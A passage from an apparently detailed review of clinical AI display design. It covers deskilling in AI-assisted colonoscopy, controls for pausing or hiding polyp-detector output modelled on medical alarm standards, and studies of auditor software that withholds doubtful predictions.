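For an endoscopist deciding whether to turn off the boxes today, the closer comparison is between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. This difference is 29 patients per 1,000 and could be due to chance. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is the wrong comparison because turning off the AI can't take her back to the time before it. If deskilling is real, it makes unaided work worse than it used to be, which harms patients whose endoscopist has the AI off.

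Frequent switching gives clinicians regular practice without AI, but in studies from Poland, Japan and Norway, clinicians with more unaided practice did not keep their skills better. The Polish endoscopists did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, far more than most proposals would give them, and their unaided detection still fell. A similar mixture in Japan came with no decline, and Norwegian endoscopists who used AI for a whole phase were no worse afterwards. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that unaided practice is useless.

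An Australian study offers some reassurance that part-time use of AI need not harm patients overall. *Availability and use of computer-aided detection during colonoscopy* (Rao, Wanigaratne and colleagues, 2026) reports on four endoscopists who used ENDO-AID in most but not all of their procedures. Their detection rate across all procedures rose from 29.0% to 41.9%. When the researchers excluded diagnostic examinations, however, the rise was only three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nurses also estimated from memory how often each doctor used the AI. The researchers did not report the unaided procedures separately, so good results with AI could have masked a decline without it.

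An endoscopist who briefly hides the AI's boxes while removing a polyp gets no practice in searching, because she has already found the polyp. To maintain her ability to find polyps without AI, she would have to leave it off while she inspects the bowel, which is when the patient could benefit most from it.

### The proposed remedies

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Simulation would avoid the risk to patients, but nobody seems to have tested whether it preserves detection in live colonoscopy. No trial has assigned some endoscopists to constant AI and others to AI with scheduled breaks, then compared both groups without it. The Polish timetable is the closest to such a schedule, but it was designed to evaluate AI, and the study had no comparison group with constant AI.

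They also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. A combined rate could stay steady while unaided work got worse. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, likewise recommends continuous monitoring of performance.

Monitoring individual endoscopists would be difficult because each does few colonoscopies without AI. If an endoscopist's true detection rate is 25%, chance alone can move her measured rate by about eight percentage points either way over 100 colonoscopies. Reliably detecting a fall like the Polish one would take roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before and 800 after. The 19 Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A department could pool its results, but if endoscopists choose when to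 turn the AI off, they may do so for easier or harder patients, which would skew the unaided rate. Assigning AI-free days in advance would largely avoid this problem. Even a reliable audit would only detect deskilling, so the department would still need a way to correct it.

For trainees, the European curriculum calls for basic competence in standard endoscopy, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose periodic sessions without AI and formal assessments. The evidence does not show that trainees need an AI-free stage. In Orzeszko's study, doctors trained with AI did better without it than conventionally trained colleagues. The less experienced Norwegians did no worse after using AI, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their result does not rule out a benefit from learning the basics unaided first. No trial has compared learning the basics unaided first with using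 AI from the start.

Budzyń and colleagues also suggest techniques that push people to think for themselves before accepting automated advice, but they say in their reply that few studies have tested such ideas on outcomes that matter to patients. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), Mori says that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

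## How should the controls be designed?

A department can schedule AI-free days in advance, but an endoscopist who wants to hide the AI's boxes during an examination depends on the controls the manufacturer has built. Hardly anyone has tested these controls against one another, so designers have to rely on small studies of displays and on the rules engineers developed for medical alarms.

### Where the control sits

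The specialist in Heinlein's study reached behind her to press a button on the equipment tower. A button there is convenient for a nurse and hard to press by accident, but the endoscopist has to free a hand to press it. Fujifilm's *Colonic Polyp Detection* (2021), a brochure for the CAD EYE detector, describes a button on the endoscope that turns detection on and off, and a second control at the processor.

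The endoscope button is probably the quickest option, because it is under the hand already steering the endoscope. However, an endoscope has only a few buttons, and teams already use them to freeze the picture or change the light. Fujifilm and Olympus both let each hospital decide what a button does, so a doctor who works in two departments may press what she thinks is the AI button and take a photograph instead.

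Giving one button two functions creates another risk. According to Olympus' *ENDO-AID Quick Reference Manual*, pressing a button on the unit switches between the two display modes, and holding it for a few seconds turns detection off. An endoscopist who only meant to move the boxes could turn detection off by holding the button too long.

A foot pedal leaves both hands free, but there may already be pedals on the floor for the water jet and for the electric current that cuts tissue. The endoscopist finds them by feel in a dark room. Stepping on the cutting pedal instead of the AI pedal could do a lot of harm, so the AI pedal should be well apart from the others and feel different.

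Voice control would free the endoscopist's hands and feet and let everyone in the room hear what the endoscopist was doing. But the microphone would have to pick up commands over suction, monitors and conversation, and a misheard remark could turn the AI off. Asking a nurse to press the tower button has most of the same advantages and needs no new technology, but it is slower. The delay matters little when turning the AI off for a whole examination, but it matters a good deal when clearing the picture during a removal.

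### Whether the AI starts on or off

Endoscopists used the detector in 52% of colonoscopies at Nehme's hospital and in 97% at Stanford, where signs on the monitors reminded them of it. If AI adds eight points to the adenoma detection rate, as in the pooled trials, raising use from 52% to 97% would increase a department's rate by 3.6 points, or 36 patients per 1,000. This is only a rough guide to what starting the AI by default could achieve, because the hospitals differed in other ways and neither tested an automatic start. A hospital could get a better estimate by randomly setting some rooms to start with the AI on and others with it off.

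The stronger argument for having the detector on by default is that people notice an unwanted display more easily than a missing one. An endoscopist sees an unwanted box at once and can remove it, but a detector that nobody remembered to start looks the same as one that has found nothing.

One objection to starting the AI automatically is that it nudges every endoscopist towards using it, when guideline panels could not agree on whether to recommend it. This objection would be stronger if the AI were hard to turn off. Leaving the AI off by default also nudges endoscopists away from using it, and the usage figures suggest that this effect is strong.

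Designers also need to decide whether the display returns to its default setting for the next patient. ENDO-AID has optional settings that start detection automatically and stop it when staff disconnect the endoscope. With both enabled, one endoscopist's decision to turn the AI off does not carry over to a colleague's patient, but someone who never wants the AI has to turn it off every time.

Hospitals could also keep the boxes hidden until withdrawal begins, since false marks are probably more common during insertion and the trials used AI only during withdrawal. But a person or software would then have to start the display at the far end of the colon. If that step failed, the whole inspection would be done without AI, which seems a serious risk to take for fewer distractions during insertion.

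### On the picture or beside it

Surgeons appear to tolerate AI output on a second screen. Kumazu, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based visualization of loose connective tissue as a dissectable layer*, tested software that colours the loose tissue along which a surgeon can safely separate organs. Ten surgeons each watched ten 30-second clips, with the plain video and the AI version on separate displays, and rated how much stress the AI display might cause them. Of the 100 ratings, 57 were "no stress", 37 were for some stress that would not get in the way, five were for stress that was acceptable on a secondary monitor, and one was for too much stress.

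The 100 ratings came from ten people, so they carry less information than 100 separate opinions would. The surgeons were not operating during the study, and the researchers had left out scenes in which the operation was not going smoothly, when a second screen might be most unwelcome. Some of the researchers were from Anaut, a company involved in the work. Most importantly, the surgeons never rated the same colours drawn on the main picture, so the study can't show that displaying the colours on a secondary monitor is less stressful.

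In *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used their software in 15 live operations to remove all or part of the stomach. A laptop took the video from the surgical camera, outlined organs and instruments in colour, and sent the result to an external monitor. Surgeons could choose which of 18 categories to show. The chief surgeon filled in two questionnaires after each operation, and the average scores were 26.7 out of 100 for workload (lower is better) and 78.3 out of 100 for usability (higher is better). No surgeon called the overlays distracting or noticed a delay.

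Fifteen operations are enough to show whether a system runs in an operating room and whether it has a fault that annoys people most of the time, but they are too few to rule out occasional trouble. Even if the operations had been independent tests, no complaints in 15 would be compatible with distraction in as many as one operation in five. They were probably not fully independent, because a surgeon who likes a system after one operation will tend to like it after the next.

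Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI did not substantially increase the surgeons' mental burden, but their study had no comparison operations without AI, so its workload score can't show whether the burden rose or fell. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) describes limits of the workload questionnaire they used, the NASA Task Load Index. Surgeons fill it in from memory after the operation, so it cannot record two difficult minutes in a three-hour procedure. It also has no scale for distraction, unlike a later version made for surgery. In one study the paper cites, heart-rate measurements showed a difference in mental fatigue between keyhole and robotic surgery, but the questionnaire did not.

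Measurements of attention are more useful for choosing where to put the marks. In Dixon's follow-up experiment, almost twice as many participants noticed a stray screw when the guidance was on a second monitor as when it was on the picture. But the clinician must look away from the picture to use a second monitor, and in colonoscopy the polyp may have left the view by the time she looks back. A sub-image beside the main picture, as on ENDO-AID, reduces how far she has to look.

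### What the marks look like

A mark can hold a clinician's attention after it disappears. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy*, tracked the eyes of nine senior endoscopists during 42 live colonoscopies. The detector drew 817 false marks, almost three per minute of withdrawal. The endoscopists' gaze moved towards 65% of these marks within half a second. Their gaze typically took 1.1 seconds to settle elsewhere, although the typical mark lasted only about a quarter of a second.

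That works out to about 13 diverted glances per colonoscopy, totaling about 14 seconds, or 3% of the withdrawal time. Hassan estimated that the time lost was nearer 1%, but he counted only the marks that made the endoscopist stop and look further.

The 65% figure may overstate how strongly the boxes draw the gaze. Luo and colleagues counted any eye movement towards the mark that lasted a tenth of a second, and an endoscopist who is constantly scanning will sometimes look that way by chance. They had no live colonoscopies without AI for comparison, but they had five endoscopists watch the same recordings with and without boxes. The boxes drew the gaze only about 26 pixels closer to the marked spot, on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. All five watched without boxes first, so they had already seen the recordings when they watched with boxes.

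False marks may do harm even when they are brief. Troya's participants looked at short-lived boxes for only a quarter of the time they were on screen, which seems to suggest little harm, but Luo also measured what happened after the box vanished, and there the harm appears larger. Showing fewer flashes should help, but a filter that waits for a mark to persist also delays the marks on real polyps.

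The shape of the mark may also matter. CAD EYE draws a box and also lights up part of a circle around the picture, on the side where the suspected polyp lies. The light covers no tissue and shows only a direction, so the endoscopist has to find the polyp herself. It might also suit the way some endoscopists already search. One resident told Heinlein that he keeps looking left and right to scan the edges of the visible bowel wall. Fujifilm presents the circle in its brochure as a way to reduce eye movement but gives no measurements.

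In *Designing Visual Markers for Continuous Artificial Intelligence Support* (2021), van Berkel, Ahmad and colleagues, a team that included gastroenterologists, designed seven markers, drew them on real colonoscopy video and asked 36 clinical staff about them in an online survey. Such a survey can identify markers that staff find confusing or ugly, but finding out which marker leads to the most polyps found or the fewest wasted glances would take a trial like Luo's recorded experiment, with the same clips shown under different markers in random order.

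### Guidance shown only on request

An overlay that appears only when the surgeon asks for it leaves the picture clear the rest of the time. In the attention experiment, however, novices with an on-demand overlay noticed the surgical clip no more often than those with an always-on wire mesh, so on-demand control showed no advantage over a sparser overlay.

Zhang and colleagues describe a patient who had dense scarring near the spleen after an earlier stomach perforation. The edge of the colon was indistinct on the ordinary monitor. Their software outlined the colon, and the surgeon divided the tissue beside it without burning the bowel. The outline plausibly helped, though nobody knows what the surgeon would have done without it.

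The same case shows a weakness of on-demand display. Surgeons will tend to ask for an outline when they can't see the structure, which is when they are least able to check it. Zhang's software was also worse at organs than at instruments. On videos from three other hospitals, 90% of the regions it labelled as the ultrasonic scalpel matched the surgeons' own labels, compared with 64% for the pancreas and 59% for the colon. Each hospital supplied only one video, so these figures are rough. An on-demand control for anatomy should at least show how reliable the software has been for the structure requested.

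### Showing only part of the output

Some systems produce several kinds of output, and a clinician may want one without the others. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this in trauma care with 35 doctors and other senior clinicians from six American health systems. Participants listened to 12 simulated cases, based on real ones, of badly injured children and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They could decide during the spoken report, which lasted about a minute and a half, or in the 30 seconds after it.

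Three cases had no AI. In three others, a display gathered the findings as the speaker reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI so that a quarter of its recommendations were wrong. They excluded one participant who had trouble with the videos, leaving 816 decisions.

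| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information only, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendation, against information only | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Participants made the right decision about 56% of the time without AI and roughly two thirds of the time with the full display. The AI did not significantly change how long they took. Adding the recommendation therefore seems to have helped, but it is unclear whether the information alone did.

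It is less clear whether the recommendations themselves produced the gain. In a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. Among final answers given before the end of the report, 64% were right with the full display and 55% with information only, although the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of this gap arises because wrong early answers that participants later corrected are not counted. Chance may explain some of the rest. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after a correct recommendation appeared, and from a right answer to a wrong one twice after an incorrect recommendation appeared.

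Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think", but a surgeon found such disagreement "discomfiting". Others worried that if they went against the AI, colleagues would trust them less or lawyers would ask questions.

Opinion is so divided that a single setting would displease many users. A separate switch for the recommendation would let those 12 hide it and keep the summary. But the study doesn't show that this compromise is safe, because the summary on its own had no clear benefit. Another option is to hide the recommendation until the clinician has made a provisional decision. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier research in which this made people less likely to accept advice, whether the advice was right or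 wrong. In trauma care, a delayed recommendation may also come too late to matter if the team has already begun to prepare blood.

In colonoscopy, CAD EYE can both mark polyps and predict their type. According to Fujifilm's *Lower gastrointestinal tract*, one button activates the system, and the lighting the endoscopist selects determines which function runs. This saves a button, but an endoscopist who wants help finding polyps and prefers to judge their type herself will get the AI's prediction when she changes the light, unless she turns the system off first.

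### Hiding the marks by stage of the procedure

SKOUT hides its boxes when a tool enters the picture, which clears the view for a removal without the endoscopist having to press anything while both hands are busy. The boxes also come back without anyone having to remember to turn them back on.

Under the rule, a visible tool is a sign that the search is over, but sometimes that is wrong. In the saline injection that Heinlein observed, the syringe was in view while the resident and the nurse were still debating whether the marked patch was a polyp. Hiding the boxes would have stopped the flicker over the syringe but also removed the mark they were discussing. An endoscopist may also discover a second polyp while removing the first.

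The software also has to recognise the tool. In Zhang's tests at other hospitals, software found about 93% of the surgical forceps that surgeons had labelled. If a polyp detector recognised tools equally well and reacted to every frame, its boxes would reappear in about seven of every 100 frames, or nearly twice a second at 25 frames per second. Flickering at that rate during a removal might be worse than leaving the boxes on. The usual remedy is to bring the boxes back only after the tool has been out of view for a second or two.

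The opposite error is more dangerous. If the software mistakes a fold, a jet of water or a plastic cap on the tip of the endoscope for a tool, it hides the boxes during the search. The endoscopist sees clean bowel wall and has no reason to suspect that boxes are hidden. A cap would be the worst case because it stays in view for the whole examination. The screen should therefore show that the boxes are hidden because of a tool, so that a colleague can notice when there isn't one. Automatic hiding should also have a time limit, after which the boxes return even if the software still detects a tool.

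Rules for surgery would fail more easily, because an operation has many stages and the same instruments appear in several of them. In an internal test, Zhang's software labelled 22% of suction instruments as forceps. This error would not affect a rule that hides the overlay whenever any instrument is present, but such a rule is useless when instruments are nearly always in view. A rule that hid an artery's outline during one stage and restored it for the next could fail just as the surgeon reached the artery. Software that withholds a single doubtful prediction raises different problems, discussed in the next section.

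### What the alarm standard requires

Clinicians have long needed a way to silence signals from patient monitors and ventilators without losing them permanently. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarm systems in medical electrical equipment, distinguishes four states by what stops and for how long.

| What stops | For a limited time | Until someone reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| The sound only | Audio paused | Audio off |
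| The sound and the visual signals | Alarm paused | Alarm off |

The equipment must show which state it is in, and it uses standard symbols to do so. A bell stands for the sound and a triangle for the alarm as a whole. A dashed cross over the symbol means paused and a solid cross means off, so staff can see whether the signal will return by itself. The standard also provides for a reminder signal that repeats at intervals while alarms are silent.

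When staff put an active alarm in the acknowledged state, its sound stays off until the problem that triggered it ends. A new problem can still trigger an audible alarm. For example, a nurse dealing with a low oxygen level can stop the noise without silencing a warning about the heart.

A pause must end by itself. The general standard doesn't set one length for all equipment, but standards for particular devices can set a maximum. ISO 80601-2-12, which covers critical care ventilators, limits an audio pause during the more serious alarms to two minutes unless the operator acts again.

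These states fit AI displays well. The Stanford endoscopists who muted their detector but kept the boxes were using the equivalent of audio off. A timed pause corresponds to alarm paused, and disabling the detector corresponds to alarm off. Most polyp detectors have no timed pause, so an endoscopist who wants a clear picture for half a minute has to switch the display off and remember to switch it back on.

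The comparison with alarms is limited because an alarm signals a condition that needs a response, whereas most new polyp boxes are false and need none. Good symbols can also go unnoticed. In the death at Massachusetts General Hospital, someone had left the monitor's main alarm off, and ten nurses continued working around it. This supports making the timed state easier to reach than the indefinite one, which ends only if someone remembers to change it.

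### How long a pause should last

No study appears to have compared pauses of different lengths during colonoscopy, but a rough estimate of their effect is possible. Withdrawals in Luo's study averaged seven minutes. An endoscopist who turns the boxes off after two minutes and forgets to turn them back on works without AI for the remaining five. If the loss is proportional to time, the AI's benefit falls by five sevenths, or 57 patients per 1,000 at the pooled trials' rates. If the boxes came back automatically after one minute, the benefit would fall by at most one seventh, or 11 patients per 1,000. It would hardly fall at all if she spent that minute removing a polyp, because she would not have been searching.

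If the pause is so short that the boxes come back while the snare is still around the polyp, the endoscopist will learn to disable the detector instead and lose the protection of a timed return. In a better design, the software checks for a tool when the pause ends and, if one is in view, waits for it to leave before restoring the boxes. The overall time limit still applies, in case the software is wrong about the tool.

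### Which alerts should break through

No clinical alert from a polyp detector seems urgent enough to interrupt a pause, because a polyp will not become dangerous in the next minute and the endoscopist can go back for it. While the boxes are hidden, the software could save a still image of each suspected polyp and show it afterwards. But at the rate in Luo's study, a one-minute pause would produce about three stills with no polyp in them, and finding the right fold again from a still could take longer than the pause.

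The team needs to know at once if the video freezes or if the detector stops working while its output is hidden. If the video freezes, the endoscopist should stop moving the endoscope.

In anaesthesia, predictions and measurements should have separate controls, so that irritation with a forecast can't lead someone to silence both. An anaesthetist who silences a forecast of low blood pressure should still hear the alarm when the pressure actually falls. The acknowledged state is a good model for the forecast, which could stay quiet about an episode the anaesthetist is already treating and sound again for a new one. In surgical navigation, a warning that the system has lost track of an instrument should appear even when the surgeon has hidden the AI's outlines, because she may still be relying on the instrument's displayed position.

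### How everyone can see that the AI is off

When no detection boxes appear, the status display has to show which of several reasons applies. CAD EYE's on-screen status distinguishes "off", which the endoscopist has chosen, from "disabled", which happens automatically under one of the special lights. ENDO-AID shows an icon while detection is active and crosses it out during standby. It presumably shows no icon when detection is off, so a nurse would have to notice that the icon is missing. A permanent label whose wording changes with the status would be safer.

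SKOUT's icon turns red for an error and green for normal operation. Colour alone is a weak signal because about one man in 12 has some form of red-green colour blindness. Words or different shapes easily solve this problem.

People can also miss a label when they are concentrating on the bowel. Nearly all of Dixon's participants with an overlay missed a loose screw beside their target, and a small icon in the corner of a monitor could easily be missed even more often. People should therefore be told of the change in another way, for example by the endoscopist saying "AI off" aloud and the nurse repeating it. The team Heinlein observed already did something similar with biopsy sites, which the nurse named and the specialist repeated.

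The software should also record each change, as GI Genius does. Zhang's system logs processing times and how long surgeons use each type of instrument, which is useful for training, but not when they hide an outline. A good log would give the time, cause and length of each interruption. If the detector keeps running while the boxes are hidden, instead of being disabled, the software can also record what it would have marked. Reviewers could then check the video for polyps that the endoscopist missed during a pause. Departments would have to be careful with such records, because endoscopists who expect their manager to count every press may leave the boxes on when they would work better without them.

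### An illustrative specification

The table applies these choices to a hypothetical polyp detector. The timings are starting points for testing. The FDA's conditions for polyp detectors, reproduced by Innolitics, already require a usability assessment, which manufacturers could use to test different timings with endoscopists on a simulator.

| Feature | Illustrative setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
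| Start | On for every new patient, when staff connect the endoscope; the team reads the status aloud before starting | Usage figures from different hospitals; no trial |
| Main control | One endoscope button, with the same function in every room; a tower button for the nurse | Existing products; observation |
| Short press | Pauses boxes and sound for 60 seconds; another short press restores them | Alarm standard; length untested |
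| Long press (two seconds) | Disables detection for this patient only; another long press restores it | Alarm standard |
| Sound | Separate mute, with its own symbol | Stanford survey |
| Marks | Thin box on the live picture; a sub-image for those who prefer it | Small attention experiments |
| Tool in view | Boxes vanish after half a second and return two seconds after the tool leaves; three minutes at most | Existing product; timings untested |
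| End of a pause | Boxes wait for a visible tool to leave, within the same three-minute limit | Reasoning only |
| Alerts that break through | Video or detector faults; no polyp marks | Reasoning only |
| Status | Words on every monitor: on, paused (with a countdown), off, hidden for tool, unavailable in this light, fault | Existing products; alarm standard |
| Reminder | While detection is off, the label pulses silently every two minutes | Alarm standard |
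| Log | Time, cause and length of every change; unseen marks recorded during pauses and tool use | Extends GI Genius's log |

Suppose the endoscopist finds a polyp during withdrawal. She presses the button once to inspect it without the box, and the label on both monitors changes to "AI paused" and starts counting down from one minute. Forty seconds later she passes a snare through the endoscope. The countdown ends while she is tightening the snare, but the software detects the tool and keeps the boxes hidden. She removes the polyp and withdraws the snare, and two seconds later the boxes return.

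An endoscopist should be able to turn off AI detection for the rest of an examination by holding down a button. She might do this when bubbles keep setting off false detection boxes and she loses patience after washing the bowel wall. She should say "AI off" aloud, and the nurse should repeat it and watch the screen more closely until the examination ends. Detection should start again when the next patient's endoscope is connected.

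## Can software decide when to withhold its own predictions?

Clinicians can hide AI output that annoys them, but they often don't notice when it has misled them. With automatic suppression, software tries to find and hide the misleading predictions. It judges each prediction separately, unlike a rule that hides the boxes at a certain stage of the procedure. Most of the evidence comes from clinicians reading scans or patient summaries outside live procedures.

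### How suppression works

A suppression system usually has two models. The first makes the prediction, for example that a ligament is torn. The second, which some researchers call an auditor, receives the first model's output and sometimes a measure of its uncertainty or details about the patient. It estimates how likely the prediction is to be wrong or to mislead. If the estimate is above a cutoff, the display stays blank or shows a message that there is no prediction. Otherwise, the clinician sees the prediction.

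Developers need past cases with known answers to train an auditor. They record which ones the first model got wrong, and the auditor learns what those cases have in common.

A software auditor could go beyond a polyp detector's confidence threshold and, ideally, estimate whether showing a prediction would do more harm than good. Wrong predictions are mainly harmful when clinicians are likely to believe them. Estimating this harm takes much more data than setting a threshold, because developers need to know what clinicians decide with and without the AI.

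### The knee experiment

Later work on suppression builds on an experiment that researchers at Peking University Third Hospital published in 2023. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 knee MRI cases for a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which helps to stabilise the knee. They judged each case twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without, in random order. The AI display gave a diagnosis, a confidence level and a colour that warned of low confidence.

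Average accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. Orthopaedic doctors with no special training in sports medicine gained the most, going from 79.0% to 95.5%, while the experts went from 96.5% to 98.2%.

Pairing each clinician's answers to the same scan with and without the AI gives 8,000 interactions. With the AI, clinicians corrected a wrong answer in 833 of them and abandoned a right one in 132. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right gave up their answer about a quarter of the time, close to the 29% in the Barrett's oesophagus experiment. They followed correct advice far more readily, changing about 97% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, compared with 36% in the Barrett's experiment.

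The AI therefore did much more good than harm, but the 132 times it misled clinicians made up nearly half of the 290 mistakes that they still made with its help. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians. All of them denied that the AI had misled them, and one called its mistakes "obvious". Before the test, the researchers had told everyone not to rely on predictions with low confidence, but clinicians still did worse with AI than without it on scans where the display showed a confidence of 25%. People who don't notice that they have been misled, and who discount a low confidence score on the screen, are unlikely to manually hide the predictions that would mislead them.

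The researchers then looked for the range in which the AI did more harm than good. Its output for each scan is a number X between 0 and 1, where values near 0 mean an intact ligament and values near 1 a torn one. They coded each interaction as Y = 0 if the AI misled the clinician, Y = 2 if it corrected her, and Y = 1 if it did neither. They fitted an ordinal logistic regression, a model for outcomes with a natural order. In standard notation it has the form

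log [P(Y ≥ k) / P(Y < k)] = aₖ + f(X) + b(G) + cD + u, for k = 1 and 2.

The left side is the log odds of a better outcome against a worse one, and aₖ sets the baseline. The term f(X) is a flexible curve, so the effect of the AI's output can rise and fall along the scale. G is the clinician's level of training, D is the share of the 40 clinicians who got the scan wrong without AI, and u is a random term for variation in the baseline.

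For every value of X, the AI's output, the model gives a probability that the AI corrects the clinician, P(Y = 2), and a probability that it misleads her, P(Y = 0). The AI is more likely to correct her when X is near 0 or 1, where it is almost always right, and more likely to mislead her in the middle, where it is wrong more often. The two probabilities are equal at 0.102 and 0.884, and the researchers proposed withholding every prediction in between. That range covers more than three quarters of the scale but only 16 of the 200 scans, because the AI's output was usually very close to 0 or 1. These thresholds also depended on the clinician's experience. The range to withhold ran from 0.035 to 0.789 for experts and from 0.130 to 0.895 for the orthopaedic doctors without sports training.

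No clinician in the study worked with this rule. The researchers estimated its effect by replacing each clinician's AI-assisted answers on the 16 scans with the answers she had given without AI. Misleading events fell from 132 to 77, the reported 41.7% reduction in automation bias. Because the simulation removed the AI from those scans, no misleading events could remain on them, so the 41.7% is the share of misleading events that had occurred there. The researchers also tested the range on the same scans and clinicians they had used to choose it, which tends to overstate how well a rule will work on new cases.

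Corrections would fall from 833 to 806 and total mistakes from 290 to 265, raising accuracy only slightly, from 96.4% to 96.7%. The other 77 misleading events came from predictions outside the range, which the rule would leave on the screen.

### What a blank means to the clinician

The simulation assumes that clinicians who see no prediction behave as if they had no AI. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. Participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of these, and each is treated differently. An AI scored each cause separately.

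Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the predictions or only some. In the second group, "the model defers to you" replaced the predictions that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. They used the true diagnoses to select these predictions, so the selection was almost perfect. It included every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. Participants also had to tick a box confirming that withholding a prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

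The table gives clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions where the AI's prediction was potentially harmful.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed nearly all the unnecessary treatment they had caused. It did not reduce missed treatment, which was as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions and significantly more common than when they worked alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite the box they had ticked. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other causes. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder with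 predictions withheld than when they saw the wrong predictions or worked alone.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors. But tiredness doesn't easily explain why missed treatment rose while unnecessary treatment stayed the same.

Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the missed treatment that results from withholding predictions. Withholding raised missed treatment by two percentage points among the 78 participants who had used such tools in their own work, compared with 13 points among the others. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more men, more physicians and more older people.

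This effect could cancel the benefit estimated in the knee study. The 16 hidden scans account for 640 of the 8,000 readings, and the rule prevented 25 mistakes. If the blank made clinicians four percentage points less accurate on those scans than they were without AI, the benefit would disappear. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians were seven points less accurate, although that difference could be due to chance and the task was much harder.

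### Whether the AI or the clinician is better at the task

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) tested suppression on a much larger scale, but with simulated clinicians. The data came from emergency departments at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For triage, a model predicted which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For discharge, it predicted which would return within 30 days. The real staff's judgements, taken from medical records, were the urgency score they gave on arrival and whether they sent the patient home.

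The simulated clinicians always accepted the AI's prediction for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or arrived with a severe complaint, and they accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else. The simulation let them change their minds only when the AI rated the patient as worse off than they had thought, because earlier research had found clinicians reluctant to dismiss a warning.

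Brown and colleagues compared three auditors. Two predicted whether the model would be wrong, one with logistic regression and the other with decision trees. The third used decision trees to predict whether the model's uncertainty would be high. The researchers estimated uncertainty, meaning how unstable a prediction is, from the disagreement among parts of the same model.

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The FDA reports the same kind of area for polyp detectors. For a risk score, the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome was rated at higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half.

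| Task | Staff alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Suppression, three auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt discharge | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Boston discharge | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |
| Vanderbilt triage | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Boston triage | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |

At discharge from Vanderbilt, the staff were much better than the AI. Showing every prediction lowered the simulated clinicians' score to the AI's level, because they accepted so many of its unnecessary warnings. Withholding the uncertain predictions raised it back to 0.914. At triage, the AI was better than the staff, so most of its advice was worth having. Showing every prediction raised the score from 0.772 to 0.796, and withholding predictions eliminated at least half of that gain. The auditor that predicted uncertainty eliminated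 almost all of it.

Some of this loss comes from how the uncertainty auditor works. The researchers labelled about half of the training predictions as high uncertainty and the rest as low. An auditor that learned these labels well would hide about half of all predictions, however good the model was. Brown and colleagues also tried an artificial model that was right 95% of the time. Showing all its predictions at Vanderbilt triage produced an AUROC of 0.941, but suppression lowered this to between 0.772 and 0.842. The lowest score equals that of the staff alone, so that auditor had presumably hidden nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision.

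Where suppression did well, it mostly undid harm the AI had caused. In the discharge task at Vanderbilt, the best auditor beat the staff alone by only 0.009. Another matched them exactly, which suggests that this auditor had in effect switched the AI off. In Boston, the staff did better at discharge without any AI than with any of the auditors. A hospital would therefore need to know whether its clinicians or its software are better at a task before it could expect suppression to help. The Barrett's experiment, where the AI was right more often than the endoscopists, looks more like triage than discharge.

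The simulation also leaves out the problem that Jabbour's experiment revealed. The simulated clinicians treat a blank as if the AI did not exist, and because they only revise a patient's risk upwards, no prediction can falsely reassure them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the triage scores. If staff rated a patient as urgent and treated him so quickly that he recovered, their rating appears in the data as a mistake.

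### Errors the auditor will not catch

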